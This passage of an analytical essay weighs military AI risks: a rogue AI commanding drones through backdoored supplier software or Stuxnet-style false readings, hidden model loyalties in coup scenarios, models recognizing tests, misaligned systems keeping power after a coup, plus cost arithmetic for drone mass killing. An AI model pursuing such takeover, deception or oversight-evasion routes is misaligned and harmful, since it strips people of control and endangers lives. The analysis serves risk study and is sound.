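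In reply, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that conquerors seldom have to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. This is a good objection to RAND's focus on extinction, since a permanent loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe. But it doesn't show that an AI could do without weapons, because killing so few people makes a whole country surrender only if the attacker can obviously kill many more. German troops were already in the Netherlands, and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht too.

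How much machinery an AI would need also depends on what it did with people afterward. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI without any robots could kill everyone and then stop working when the electricity failed, or it could rule over people who did the physical work. To rule a world without people, it would need robots that could run the mines, chip factories and power stations. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, which is much more confident that advanced AI would win, similarly concludes that ordinary drones and biological weapons would be enough to kill people, and that the hard part would be automating the economy first.

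An AI that still depended on people couldn't kill them all, but it might coerce them, and armed machines would be useful for that. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Lee debate how long this dependence will last. Cotra, who works for the AI evaluation group METR, guesses that today's AI systems rely on the work of tens of millions of people. Coercing that many, in dozens of countries, would take a huge force. Cotra is more worried about a later stage, when AI might need only a few thousand or a few hundred people. Frightened or willing helpers could then do the work, and a modest number of drones could guard them.

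### What it would take to seize an army's machines

Karnofsky and Lee disagree about much of this, but both worry about military drones. Karnofsky writes that AIs could fairly easily defend a piece of territory if they were already operating many of these drones. Lee considers rogue or hacked drones one of the most plausible existential risks from AI. An AI might not need a whole army. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is mainly about people seizing power, notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

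An AI could take over a force of armed machines and keep it only if the weapons were on a network, one system could command many of them, people could not cut that system off, and machines could maintain and resupply the weapons.

**Networked weapons.** Many small drones are hard to reach over a network. In Ukraine, both sides have automated drones largely so that they can keep flying without a radio link, so the more autonomous drones have often been less networked. Command systems such as Maven, however, are built as networks, and an intruder could try to steal any user's account.

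But an AI might not need to contact a drone in flight, because someone loads the drone's software before launch and developers keep retraining it. An AI that secretly altered the recognition software at a supplier could misdirect thousands of drones, even if they never connected to anything again. Karnofsky raises a similar possibility, in which unsuspecting people manufacture robots with back doors. On the whole, this condition holds for headquarters and probably for many suppliers, but much less for the drones themselves.

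**One system commanding many weapons.** One system can easily command many drones in good conditions. In a 2024 light show in Shenzhen, a single computer controlled more than 10,000 drones, though they followed preset routes and nobody was jamming them. There is little public evidence of anything comparable in combat. The drones in the Zaporizhzhia and Chasiv Yar attacks reportedly flew without a link to any commander, and people give the orders when Maven is used.

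In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, started a project called Agent Network to develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another project, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI. Both had six months to produce a first demonstration. "Decision support" implies that people will still decide, but "kill chain execution" could mean that agents will do much more than advise. As far as outsiders can tell, no single AI system commands a large force yet, but the United States is openly working toward something like that.

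People can nearly always stop an AI from using today's small drones if they realize they need to. People charge the battery, attach the warhead and carry the drone to the launch site, and it then flies for less than an hour. An AI could change its orders after launch only through a radio link, which people can jam or switch off.

Noticing the problem may be harder. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, showed technicians at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant false readings while it reportedly ruined about 1,000 centrifuges there. Lee recommends keeping military hardware and other critical systems on physically separate networks. That would help, but the Iranian plant was also cut off from the internet, and the worm probably got in on a USB stick.

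**Machines that maintain machines.** This condition is the furthest from being met. *Physical AI* (2026), a generally enthusiastic survey of robotics, still counts energy, materials, equipment and maintenance as essential constraints. Cotra believes factories are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but accepts that the robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra mainly blames their software, which could improve quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too, because robot hands have a poor sense of touch and the machines need frequent repair. Lee also doubts that an AI would know everything it needed to run a chip factory, since thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

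Durability matters as much as production, because over the long run

working robots = robots built per year × average working life in years.

If factories built ten million robots a year and each lasted a week, fewer than 200,000 would be working at any one time. If each lasted ten years, there would eventually be 100 million.

Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI systems will be able to sustain themselves and keep growing without people within 10 years. In *Self-sufficient AI*, published in January 2026, Cotra described 5 to 10 years as plausible. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years. Suppose factories build 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. They will have built about 10 million after 10 years, and it will take until the twelfth year to build enough to replace 30 million workers one for one,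 even if no robot ever breaks. This suggests that Cotra's date requires something faster than ordinary industrial growth, but doesn't rule it out, because specialized machines could reduce the number needed and output could more than double each year.

Some people expect that. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI able to do people's mental work could soon do physical work too, and that a fully automated economy would double its output about every year. That estimate assumes the automation is already complete, so it is little help in predicting how long automation would take. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable general-purpose robots. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) stresses that an AI's dependence on resources that people control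 could decline gradually rather than end all at once.

During that decline, an AI might direct human workers instead of replacing them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* places this stage before robot factories, because it requires better thinking but not better machines. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do all the work, but doubts that people would put up with it.

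An AI could use armed machines to threaten people who refused to cooperate. Connecting these machines to a general model would therefore give it one of the means of ending human control, though a temporary one. The threat would last as long as the batteries and ammunition did, or longer if the people being threatened kept recharging the drones. The AI would still depend on those people and on everyone who supplied them.

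### How smaller wars might loosen control

War could affect how quickly armies connect powerful AI to their forces, and how well anyone supervises it. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang studied civil wars, proxy wars, wars between a great power and a smaller country, and every other kind of war except direct ones between great powers. They ask whether researchers are wrong to treat these wars as a minor source of catastrophic risk from AI, and consider whether the wars could draw in the great powers, make terrorism deadlier, or increase the expected harm from losing control of AI.

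Kempkey and colleagues broke the risk from great-power war and from terrorism into factors and judged how each factor might change. They didn't do this for loss of control, because the result would have looked more precise than the evidence allowed. They call their discussion of loss of control the most speculative part of the paper and present it as a subject for more research, not as a finding.

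Kempkey and colleagues start with the pressure to deploy AI quickly. An army that is short of time and resources may put a system into service before anyone has made sure that it does what its users intend. Their concern is more with AI connected to command, logistics and intelligence than with individual weapons. The argument assumes that safety requires a real sacrifice of speed or performance, and that leaders fear defeat more than they fear a misaligned machine. They acknowledge that safety might require little sacrifice, and that leaders at war might become more cautious about unpredictable systems, since a failure could be disastrous. They also aren't sure that smaller wars would add much to the pressure that competition over AI will create anyway.

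War might also lead people to give AI wider powers. After years of fighting, a fragile state may not have enough officials and officers to analyze intelligence, coordinate its forces and make decisions, so it may give some of their jobs to AI. If the system is misaligned, access to secret data will help it understand its situation, and authority to issue orders will help it pursue its own objectives. If it no longer needs approval for each action, people may take longer to notice that it is doing so. But if the AI assists officials without replacing them, the state could have better records, less corruption and more control than before.

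Finally, Kempkey and colleagues expect war to make misbehaving AI harder to detect and stop. Leaders who believe that early use of AI will bring a decisive advantage may build it into their forces too deeply to remove easily. Many different AI systems would also be interacting, and they could fail together in ways that nobody would notice by watching any one of them. Outsiders might not know what was happening in the war zone, or might see the damage without being able to tell that an AI had caused it. Even if they worked that out, they might have no safe way to reach the system and no legal authority to shut it down. Satellite images and AI monitoring could make war zones easier to observe, so the paper suggests intervening may be the bigger problem.

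The argument depends on smaller countries and armed groups obtaining AI capable enough to be hard to control. That no longer seems distant, since recent open models were only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. There is less evidence for the rest of the argument. Ukraine has been under extreme pressure for years and has automated its drones about as fast as it could, which fits the paper's account. But it has, at least officially, kept its ban on fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack. Autonomous weapons play only a small part in the paper's account of loss of control, mainly by encouraging leaders to believe that whoever adopts military AI first will win.

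### Whether armed forces would keep control for their own reasons

Commanders have good reasons to reject a weapon that might not obey them, whatever they think about existential risk. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot battery's software let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, says incidents like these led to decades of investment in testing. It predicts that lack of trust will replace lack of ability as the main limit on military use of AI. Armies also have to protect their weapons from enemy hackers, and much of that protection would also work against a rogue AI.

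The January memo shows that senior officials don't always put reliability first. It directs the US armed forces to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". It calls for the newest AI models to be available to troops within 30 days of public release, and it creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law. The directive on autonomous weapons is policy, not law, so on a literal reading the board might be able to waive parts of it. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy's own strategy repeats the trade-off between speed and alignment. The department's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. They use it for everything from office work to planning and combat operations, but the number of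 users doesn't show whether any model can direct weapons.

The memo does require obedience in one sense, since it rules out models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. But an army also has to be able to tell whether a system is obedient, and CNAS explains why the old testing methods may not be enough. Engineers can trace the rules in conventional software, but a neural network learns its behavior from data and may learn the wrong objective without failing any test. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. Some language models also seem to recognize tests. In some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor.

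CNAS adds that misalignment may be more likely to surface in war, where conditions change quickly and an enemy is trying to confuse the system. Each improvement in a model also gives its users a reason to extend its access. A planning model becomes more useful when connected to the command system, and a hacking model when connected to the open internet. The military preference for reliable systems probably protects well against faults in the narrow software in today's drones, because soldiers notice when a drone keeps missing tanks. It protects less well against a general model that has done well in every test and exercise, because a careful commander would be most willing to give more authority to such a model.

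## Mass killing and seizure of power with few people

An army that replaces soldiers with machines also loses people who might refuse an order. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre described such refusals as one of the last checks on dictators. When communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, some security forces refused to fire on people they saw as friends and family. But soldiers don't always refuse, as when Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

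Killing on a large scale has usually needed many willing people too. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that around 200,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which killed at least half a million. Jones (2021) argues in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* that an army that buys twice as many guns can't do twice the harm unless it also recruits twice as many soldiers. One person, however, could launch a swarm of autonomous weapons of any size. In the comments under an essay by Kyle Bogosian, who thinks campaigns against autonomous weapons are a mistake, one reader objected that you can already kill someone with a bullet that costs a quarter, and another replied that the main cost of doing so is labor.

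If autonomous weapons remove the need for many soldiers, a few people might be able to kill a great many. A leader might also be able to take or keep power without soldiers' consent.

### Slaughterbots

The Future of Life Institute made the short film *Slaughterbots* with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and released it in 2017. In the film, palm-sized quadcopters recognize a person's face, fly to the person's head and set off a small explosive charge. Terrorists soon get hold of them and carry out mass killings around the world. Millions of people have watched the film, and campaigners now use "slaughterbot" as a name for this kind of weapon.

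Scharre called the film "very much science fiction" in an article that CNAS (2017) excerpted. He didn't dispute that engineers could build the drones, but Mind Matters (2018) quotes his objections to the scenario's other assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody would have an effective defense, and that terrorists would obtain military-grade weapons and be capable of large coordinated attacks. In a reply quoted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark argued that, as a logical consequence of autonomy, a small number of people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of weapons that don't need individual supervision.

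This argument applies only to launching a swarm, since the swarm's size is still limited by how many drones someone has built and delivered. People therefore disagree mostly about money, factories, defenses and motives.

### Aguirre's arithmetic

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, makes the case most fully in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He also argues there that autonomous weapons could start wars by accident and that regulating them would set a precedent for advanced AI, but his claim about mass destruction concerns only small weapons designed to kill people. He defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person directly cause many deaths "with very little additional support structure".

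Most people use "weapons of mass destruction" to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and Aguirre concedes that the term is poorly defined. His definition counts the people who use a weapon but not those who make it. That seems fair, because nuclear weapons would fail a test that also counted their makers. A crew of 12 dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, but an enormous workforce had built it.

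His cost estimate works as follows:

cost per death = price of a drone × delivery factor ÷ share of drones that kill someone.

Aguirre assumed that mass production could cut the price of a drone to $100, that half the drones would succeed, and that delivery would double the cost. That gives $100 × 2 ÷ 0.5, or $400 per death. Killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million. He compared this with a 100-kiloton nuclear weapon, which would kill an estimated 200,000 people if it exploded over downtown San Francisco. He concluded that the drones would be about as cost-effective and far cheaper to develop, and might all fit in one 40-foot shipping container.

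The war in Ukraine now provides better numbers than Aguirre had. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a recent essay that largely agrees with him, puts the price of an armed FPV drone at $500 and reports that 75 percent of drones never reach their targets. Terminal guidance adds as little as $150 to the price and, on CSIS's figures, raises the success rate to about 75 percent. Like Aguirre, the table doubles the cost to account for delivery, and it counts every hit as one death.

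| Assumptions | Price per drone | Share that hit | Cost per death | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's, 2020 | $100 | 50% | $400 | 200,000 | $40 million |
| Typical FPV drone | $500 | 25% | $4,000 | 400,000 | $400 million |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | $650 | 75% | $1,733 | 133,000 | $173 million |

Using the essay's price of $500 for a guidance module, instead of $150, would raise the last total to $267 million. At wartime prices, the attack would cost roughly four to ten times what Aguirre expected, but many governments could still afford it.

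Unlike a slaughterbot, an FPV drone usually carries about a kilogram of explosives, so one could kill several people in a crowd. But CSIS's success rate includes near misses, which many people would survive. FPV drones are also much bulkier than slaughterbots. If each takes up 25 liters, a 40-foot container holds about 2,700, and the 133,000 guided drones would need about 50 containers. The essay calculates that a container of the same size could hold 82,700 drones of a much smaller model, though even then Aguirre's 200,000 would need three containers.

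The biggest difference is that people choose the targets of nearly all the drones behind these hit rates. At 15 minutes per flight, 133,000 flights would take 33,000 hours of piloting, or 33 hours without a break for each of a thousand pilots, all willing to massacre civilians. Full autonomy would remove the need for those pilots, which matters more than whether each death costs $400 or $4,000.

Software that kills indiscriminately is also easier to write than software an army would trust, because an attacker who wants to kill anyone in a city hardly needs the software to distinguish between people.

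In a 2022 chapter on military AI and global catastrophes, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke compared Aguirre's $40 million with the price of nuclear weapons. An American Minuteman missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million, and estimates for a North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. They judged drone swarms less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. The Ukrainian figures make drones look even less cost-effective. But a country can't get a warhead at those prices without first paying for a nuclear program and obtaining uranium or plutonium, whereas drone parts are widely sold.

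### Bogosian's objections and the war in Ukraine

Bogosian, who once served in a field artillery unit, replied to Aguirre in the comments under his essay. He argued that cheap drones would be a poor way to kill large numbers of civilians, even if nobody had prepared for the attack.

His first objection was about distance. A $100 micro-drone could fly only about 100 meters, he wrote, and one with more range would cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. Even at 20 kilometers per hour, drones released from one container would need half an hour to reach everyone within 10 kilometers, and by then people would have heard explosions and warned each other by phone. Experience in the war has mostly answered this objection for drones that cost $500. An FPV drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers 10 kilometers in six minutes, and *Drone WMDs* reports that basic FPV drones fitted with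 gliding wings have flown more than 40 miles beyond the front. Nobody has shown that a $100 drone can do anything similar.

An attacker could shorten the distances by launching from several places, but Bogosian expected this to complicate the logistics and timing. Ukraine did it in June 2025, when drones flew out of trucks parked near several Russian air bases. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own pilot, and took more than 18 months to prepare. The method therefore works, at least for a national intelligence service with a lot of time, but an attack on the scale Aguirre describes would need more than a thousand times as many drones.

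Bogosian next argued that few people are outdoors at any given moment. Most are in buildings or vehicles, and they would only have to stay there until the drones' batteries ran out. *Drone WMDs* answers that the drones could land and wait, switching on a low-power sensor every few seconds. Some would get into buildings through doors and windows. The rest would lie beside roads for days or weeks like landmines, so survivors couldn't fetch food or reach a hospital, and many of the deaths would come after the first attack.

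Pilots in Ukraine already land drones beside roads and wait for vehicles to pass. Drones that map the inside of a building and find people in it have existed since at least 2022, but they typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. The essay predicts that an expendable version will cost thousands of dollars within a few years. At $5,000 per drone and a 50 percent success rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $2 billion, which is no longer cheap compared with a nuclear warhead.

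Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the river from Russian positions, is probably the closest real case to a drone siege. Russian pilots have hunted civilians there with small drones. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry reported that these attacks had killed almost 150 people in and around the city since the previous July, injured hundreds more and driven thousands out. It concluded that the attacks were crimes against humanity. The death toll supports Bogosian's view that shelter and warnings save most people, even in a city that isn't ringed by defenses. But the attacks also made ordinary life nearly impossible, which supports the other side. The pilots chose their victims one at a time, so the attacks don't show what 100,000 drones would do in an afternoon.

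Bogosian suggested defending against drones with covered sidewalks, guns that shoot them down, and defensive drones. Scharre also expected countermeasures. Both were right that people would respond. Ukrainians have since put up miles of netting over roads and streets, and the Ukrainian and Russian armies both use interceptor drones. But these defenses came after years of attacks. Bogosian thought it unrealistic to expect such preparations in peacetime, and a city where armed drones had never been used would have few of them.

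Jamming has been the war's most effective defense against small drones, but it wouldn't stop a drone that needs no signal. Many of the 75 percent of drones that now fail would get through if they were autonomous. Nets, guns and interceptors would still work, but only if they were already in the right place.

Bogosian's last objection was that hundreds of thousands of killing machines are beyond the means of a terrorist group, and that an army wouldn't build weapons for mass murder and then lose them. Aguirre agreed that smaller states were a far greater risk than terrorists, but added that manufacturers sell weapons abroad and that armies do lose them. The war in Ukraine has shown that states can build drones in these numbers. Ukraine made nearly 2 million in 2024, and *Autonomous Systems Wage War* cites President Putin's April 2025 statement that Russia had made 1.5 million in a year.

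Terrorists still seem unlikely to be able to use drones for mass killing. After someone sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, predicted that terrorists would launch larger and more autonomous attacks, but not on a scale that would make drones weapons of mass destruction. He also believed that governments could keep the technology from terrorists. That looks less likely now that so many companies sell it, but one person still can't easily buy, arm and hide 100,000 drones.

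Bogosian also pointed out in 2020 that nobody seemed to be developing slaughterbots three years after the film, which suggested to him that they weren't very useful. No army is yet publicly known to have fielded a tiny drone that uses facial recognition to hunt people. Armies have preferred larger drones that can also destroy vehicles. *Drone WMDs* argues that the likely customers for slaughterbots are weaker states that want a non-nuclear way to deter a superpower. That is plausible, but no such state has announced a program.

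Scharre wrote in a 2018 reply, excerpted in CNAS (2018), that the dispute was as much about sociology and politics as about engineering. The war has settled more of the engineering questions than the political ones. A large state could probably build the swarm Aguirre described, at several times his price, and an unprepared city would be very vulnerable to it. Whether 100,000 people would die depends on whether the drones could reach people indoors, which nobody has demonstrated cheaply, and on whether a government would want to carry out such an attack.

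### From one city to everyone

Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths within a few years, across several regions. Based on the lower two rows of the table, killing one million people would take between 1.3 million and 4 million drones and cost $1.7 billion to $4 billion. In 2022 they doubted that anyone could get so many drones, citing a 2019 forecast by the defense publisher Jane's that the world would buy 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. Ukraine alone built nearly a thousand times that number in one year, so production is no longer much of an obstacle for a country at war.

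Maas and colleagues gave other reasons for doubt that have held up better. An attacker would have to get the drones to cities in several regions without losing most of them on the way. Most states that could do this already have missiles, and some have nuclear weapons.

Killing all 8.2 billion people with guided FPV drones would take about 11 billion drones, costing about $14 trillion, if each successful drone kills one person, as in the table. Making them at 4 million a year would take more than 2,700 years, and the factory workers would also be targets.

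In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin made a similar calculation with $30 drones that never miss and arrived at $300 billion to kill 10 billion people. He thought extinction would be possible only if drones cost less than $10, perhaps less than $1, and could travel more than 1,000 kilometers, possibly on a larger carrier. Defenses would also have to lag far behind, and countries would have to build huge stockpiles during a new cold war or world war. An accident or a hacker would then have to turn the drones against everyone. He also assumed that this would not happen if much more capable AI arrived first. His estimate of the probability, about 1 percent, is a guess. Even a swarm that killed nine people in ten would leave hundreds of millions alive. Turchin worries more that drones would add to the destruction in a world war fought with nuclear and biological weapons, and that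 the combination might bring down civilization.

For now, drone swarms by themselves therefore pose at most a catastrophic risk. But a government could commit atrocities with them that fall well below the threshold of a global catastrophe. Aguirre thinks drones are more likely to be used than other weapons of mass destruction because they can kill selectively. An attacker could spare children, target one ethnic group and leave buildings standing, and might find it easier to justify the killing. Maas and colleagues leave genocide and mass repression as cases for further study. A government that attacked its own people wouldn't have to ship drones abroad or get them past another country's defenses.

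### Taking power without soldiers' consent

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely face even an attempt. Forethought's 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups attributes this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers will be loyal too. Anyone planning a coup has to approach people who might refuse or report the plan. Machines that obeyed one person would remove that difficulty, even if they made up only part of the army.

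Forethought's paper describes four ways someone might get control of such machines. The table lists what each would require and the main safeguards the paper proposes.

| Route | What it requires | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal machines | An army buys robots that put one leader's orders above the law | Spread command among several officials; train the machines to refuse illegal orders |
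| Secret loyalty | A developer hides a loyalty that tests miss | Independent audits of models and training data; several suppliers |
| Hacking | One group has far better cyber AI than everyone else, and many weapons share the same flaws | Use the best cyber AI to secure military systems before deploying them widely |
| Secret arms build-up | AI designs and manufactures weapons with hardly any human workers | Government oversight of weapons development and of how AI companies use computing power |

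All four need AI well beyond what existed when Forethought published the paper in April 2025. The first three also need an army to have replaced many soldiers with machines that can do their work, which includes guarding a parliament, searching a building and arresting a minister as well as attacking. Today's drones can do a little of this. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* describes a mission in the war in Ukraine in which soldiers surrendered to drones by holding up cardboard signs. The commander didn't lose a single infantryman, but people still had to guard the prisoners afterward.

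A drone force today also depends on its crews, so a general who wanted to use it in a coup would need their cooperation. That may be easier to get than the cooperation of soldiers facing a crowd, because drone crews can work far away and might not know what a flight is for. Drones could probably help loyal troops carry out a coup now, by killing a leader or keeping rival units in their barracks, but they couldn't replace the troops.

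The secret build-up looks furthest away because it needs factories that run almost without people. Open loyalty is perhaps the most worrying of the four because it needs no plot at the start. A president who is commander in chief can give a respectable reason for requiring military robots to follow presidential orders. Forethought describes a scenario in which an army buys robots in a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. That omission might not matter until the head of state gave an illegal order, possibly years later.

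Secret loyalty would be harder to arrange. Researchers have trained models that hide their aims, but Forethought considers these models crude and easy to expose. It expects the danger to grow once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. The head of a company could then tell one generation to build a secret loyalty into the next, without involving any employee who might report it.

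Hacking has become more realistic since the paper came out, because models can now take over defended test networks unaided. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, which discusses the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a country's important systems at a decisive moment. It also expects rivals, and eventually open models, to catch up quickly. That would make disruption more common but the kind of coup Forethought describes harder, because the plotters' advantage depends on nobody else having equally good AI. Plotters who disrupted a government's computer systems would also still need a way to take control of the government.

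### Machines that refuse orders

Bogosian doubts that autonomous weapons would be so obedient. He argued in his original essay that a machine that could reason well enough to replace a soldier would probably be as skeptical of strange and apparently unlawful orders as a soldier is. He was answering the worry that hackers might take over such weapons, but the same reasoning would apply to orders from a general planning a coup.

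An AI system that can recognize an unlawful order won't necessarily refuse it, because developers can train it to obey. Forethought notes that armies currently design military AI to follow instructions and leave legal judgments to people. It wants future systems to refuse orders that would help a coup, even when a commander insists that the orders are legal.

Aguirre pointed out in 2020 that weapons that can't disobey remove an existing barrier to atrocities, but that giving them the ability to disobey means they might also resist people who have good reason to stop them. A robot that refuses to surround a parliament has to judge who holds lawful authority, perhaps during a constitutional crisis in which the courts and the president disagree. If it judges badly, or if its training went wrong in some other way, the government may be unable to correct it. Safety researchers usually want AI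 systems to accept correction from the people in charge, which protects well against misaligned machines but very poorly against a president who wants to be a dictator.

One way to reduce the conflict is to let machines refuse to attack but never refuse to shut down. A robot that has shut down can't carry out a massacre or easily seize power. But an enemy or a plotter could switch off the loyal machines, so the authority to shut them down would also have to be shared. Forethought's proposal to route orders through several officials has a similar drawback, because it would slow decisions and armies automate partly to act faster than a committee can.

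Buying from several suppliers seems more practical. If three companies build an army's robots with different software, a single hidden loyalty or flaw is unlikely to affect all the robots. Having several suppliers helps much less against a leader whom all the robots openly obey.

Forethought accepts that a determined leader could also remove many of the safeguards. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board shows how easily an administration can make it possible to waive internal rules, even if it only wants to buy technology faster. Limits in legislation would be harder to remove. More hopefully, Forethought argues that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act if they already had a loyal army but wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards to get one.

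### What would make a dictatorship permanent

A coup in one country, however violent, is not an existential catastrophe if people can later undo it. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, and North Korea's ruling family has held power for longer. A reader commenting on Aguirre's essay was more worried about a lasting worldwide dictatorship, and thought autonomous weapons might make autocracies stable even without popular support. The only numerical estimates of this risk the reader knew of came from the economist Bryan Caplan, who guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand.

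A little arithmetic shows how demanding permanence is. If a regime has a constant probability *p* of falling in any year, then

chance of lasting *n* years = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A regime with a 2 percent chance of falling each year has a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. If loyal machines halved the yearly risk to 1 percent, that chance would rise to 37 percent, which would be terrible for the people living under the regime. But its chance of lasting a thousand years would still be only about 1 in 23,000. The yearly risk would have to fall below 0.07 percent for the regime to have an even chance of lasting that long. To reduce the risk that far, a machine army would have to be combined with something that removed nearly all the other ways dictatorships end.

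Dictators die, and their successors often change course or fight each other. Dictators also depend on workers who can strike and allies who can betray them. Other countries can defeat them, or do so much better that the dictators' own officials lose faith. Forethought thinks sufficiently advanced AI could remove all of these threats. AI workers could replace strikers and even the allies who had helped with the coup. AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's goals long after the ruler's death. And if the coup took place in the country with the best AI, very fast progress might let that country dominate the rest.

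Today's military AI would help a dictator rule permanently in only one way, by letting them use force with fewer people. A dictator with a million drones but no automated economy would still need human workers, and frightened people tend to work badly and hide things from the government. The dictator would also have foreign enemies with their own drones. Permanent rule seems to require AI that can run an economy and a state, and a leader who controlled such AI would have many sources of power besides weapons. The reader who raised the possibility of permanent rule accepted that it might be a stronger reason to work on surveillance or global governance than on autonomous weapons.

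The ruler would also depend on the machines being loyal. Someone who replaced soldiers, officials and allies with AI would have very few people left to check on it, fight it or shut it down. Forethought accepts that a misaligned system might go along with a coup and later take power for itself. One commenter on Forethought's argument thinks this is likely enough that human coups and AI takeovers shouldn't be treated as alternatives, because anyone who uses AI to seize a country makes it very easy for the AI to keep control of that country.

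## Accidental war, faster war and nuclear weapons

A clash between drones could help start a war that escalates to nuclear weapons, though drones are unlikely to destroy humanity by themselves. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" for great-power conflict, nuclear war and the dangers of advanced AI. According to the report, most of the large organizations in this field concentrate on humanitarian harm, and few people study less dramatic problems such as the pace of military decisions.

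To apply Ord's formula, we need to know how much military AI raises the chance of a great-power or nuclear war. It might do so by making leaders more willing to fight, making battles too fast for people to stop, or giving nuclear commanders bad information.

### When fewer soldiers die

Suppose a president wants to destroy a militia's base across a border. If the president sends 500 soldiers, some may be killed or captured. If drones can do the job, the president risks little more than losing the drones, and may approve a raid that would otherwise have seemed too risky. If it goes well, more raids will probably follow. Each one could kill the wrong people, such as a larger country's military advisers, and that country might retaliate.

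Aguirre makes a similar argument in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. He writes that the United States has shown little reluctance to carry out drone strikes in certain countries. He expects autonomous weapons to weaken the remaining reluctance by reducing collateral damage, and he expects other countries to follow. He gives no measurement of this effect.

Bogosian replied that governments decide on war mainly for reasons of national interest. He didn't think history showed them becoming much more willing to fight as their weapons became more precise. He also pointed out that a lower threshold for conflict doesn't necessarily mean more harm from conflict. For small probabilities,

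chance of a major war ≈ number of clashes × chance that each clash escalates.

If ten clashes occur in a decade and each has a 1 percent chance of growing into a major war, the total risk is about 10 percent. Autonomous weapons could double the number of clashes without changing that total if they also halved the chance that each one escalated. Bogosian expects escalation to be less likely when fewer people die at the start, other things being equal.

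In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate. This supports Bogosian's argument. But an Iranian commander said that a crewed American aircraft had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to fire at it. The drone's lack of a crew may therefore have made Iran more likely to shoot as well as making the United States less likely to retaliate, and we can't tell from one incident which effect is usually larger.

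Bogosian's reply is strongest when machines destroy other machines, but armies today mostly use drones to attack people. The reply is much weaker in those cases because the side under attack still has deaths to avenge.

Autonomous weapons could also make it harder to predict who would win a war. Aguirre argues that a weapon that improves as fast as software could cancel advantages the major powers spent decades building. A government might then attack because it overestimates its new weapons or fears it is about to lose its lead.

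### Machines that react to each other

On May 6, 2010, US share prices were already down when they fell another 5 or 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. US regulators traced much of this "flash crash" to trading programs reacting to one another. One fund's program was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts, and it sold faster whenever trading volume rose. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster still. The fall ended soon after an automatic safeguard halted trading in those contracts for five seconds.

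In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Scharre asked whether armies could accidentally start a "flash war" in the same way. For example, two navies could be patrolling a disputed strait with armed drone boats when one boat swerves to avoid a fishing net. The other navy's software classifies the swerve as the start of an attack and sinks the boat. The first navy's remaining boats return fire, and within minutes aircraft on both sides have joined a battle that nobody ordered.

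How fast such a battle grows depends on how strongly each side responds. If each side fires *r* weapons for every one fired at it, then

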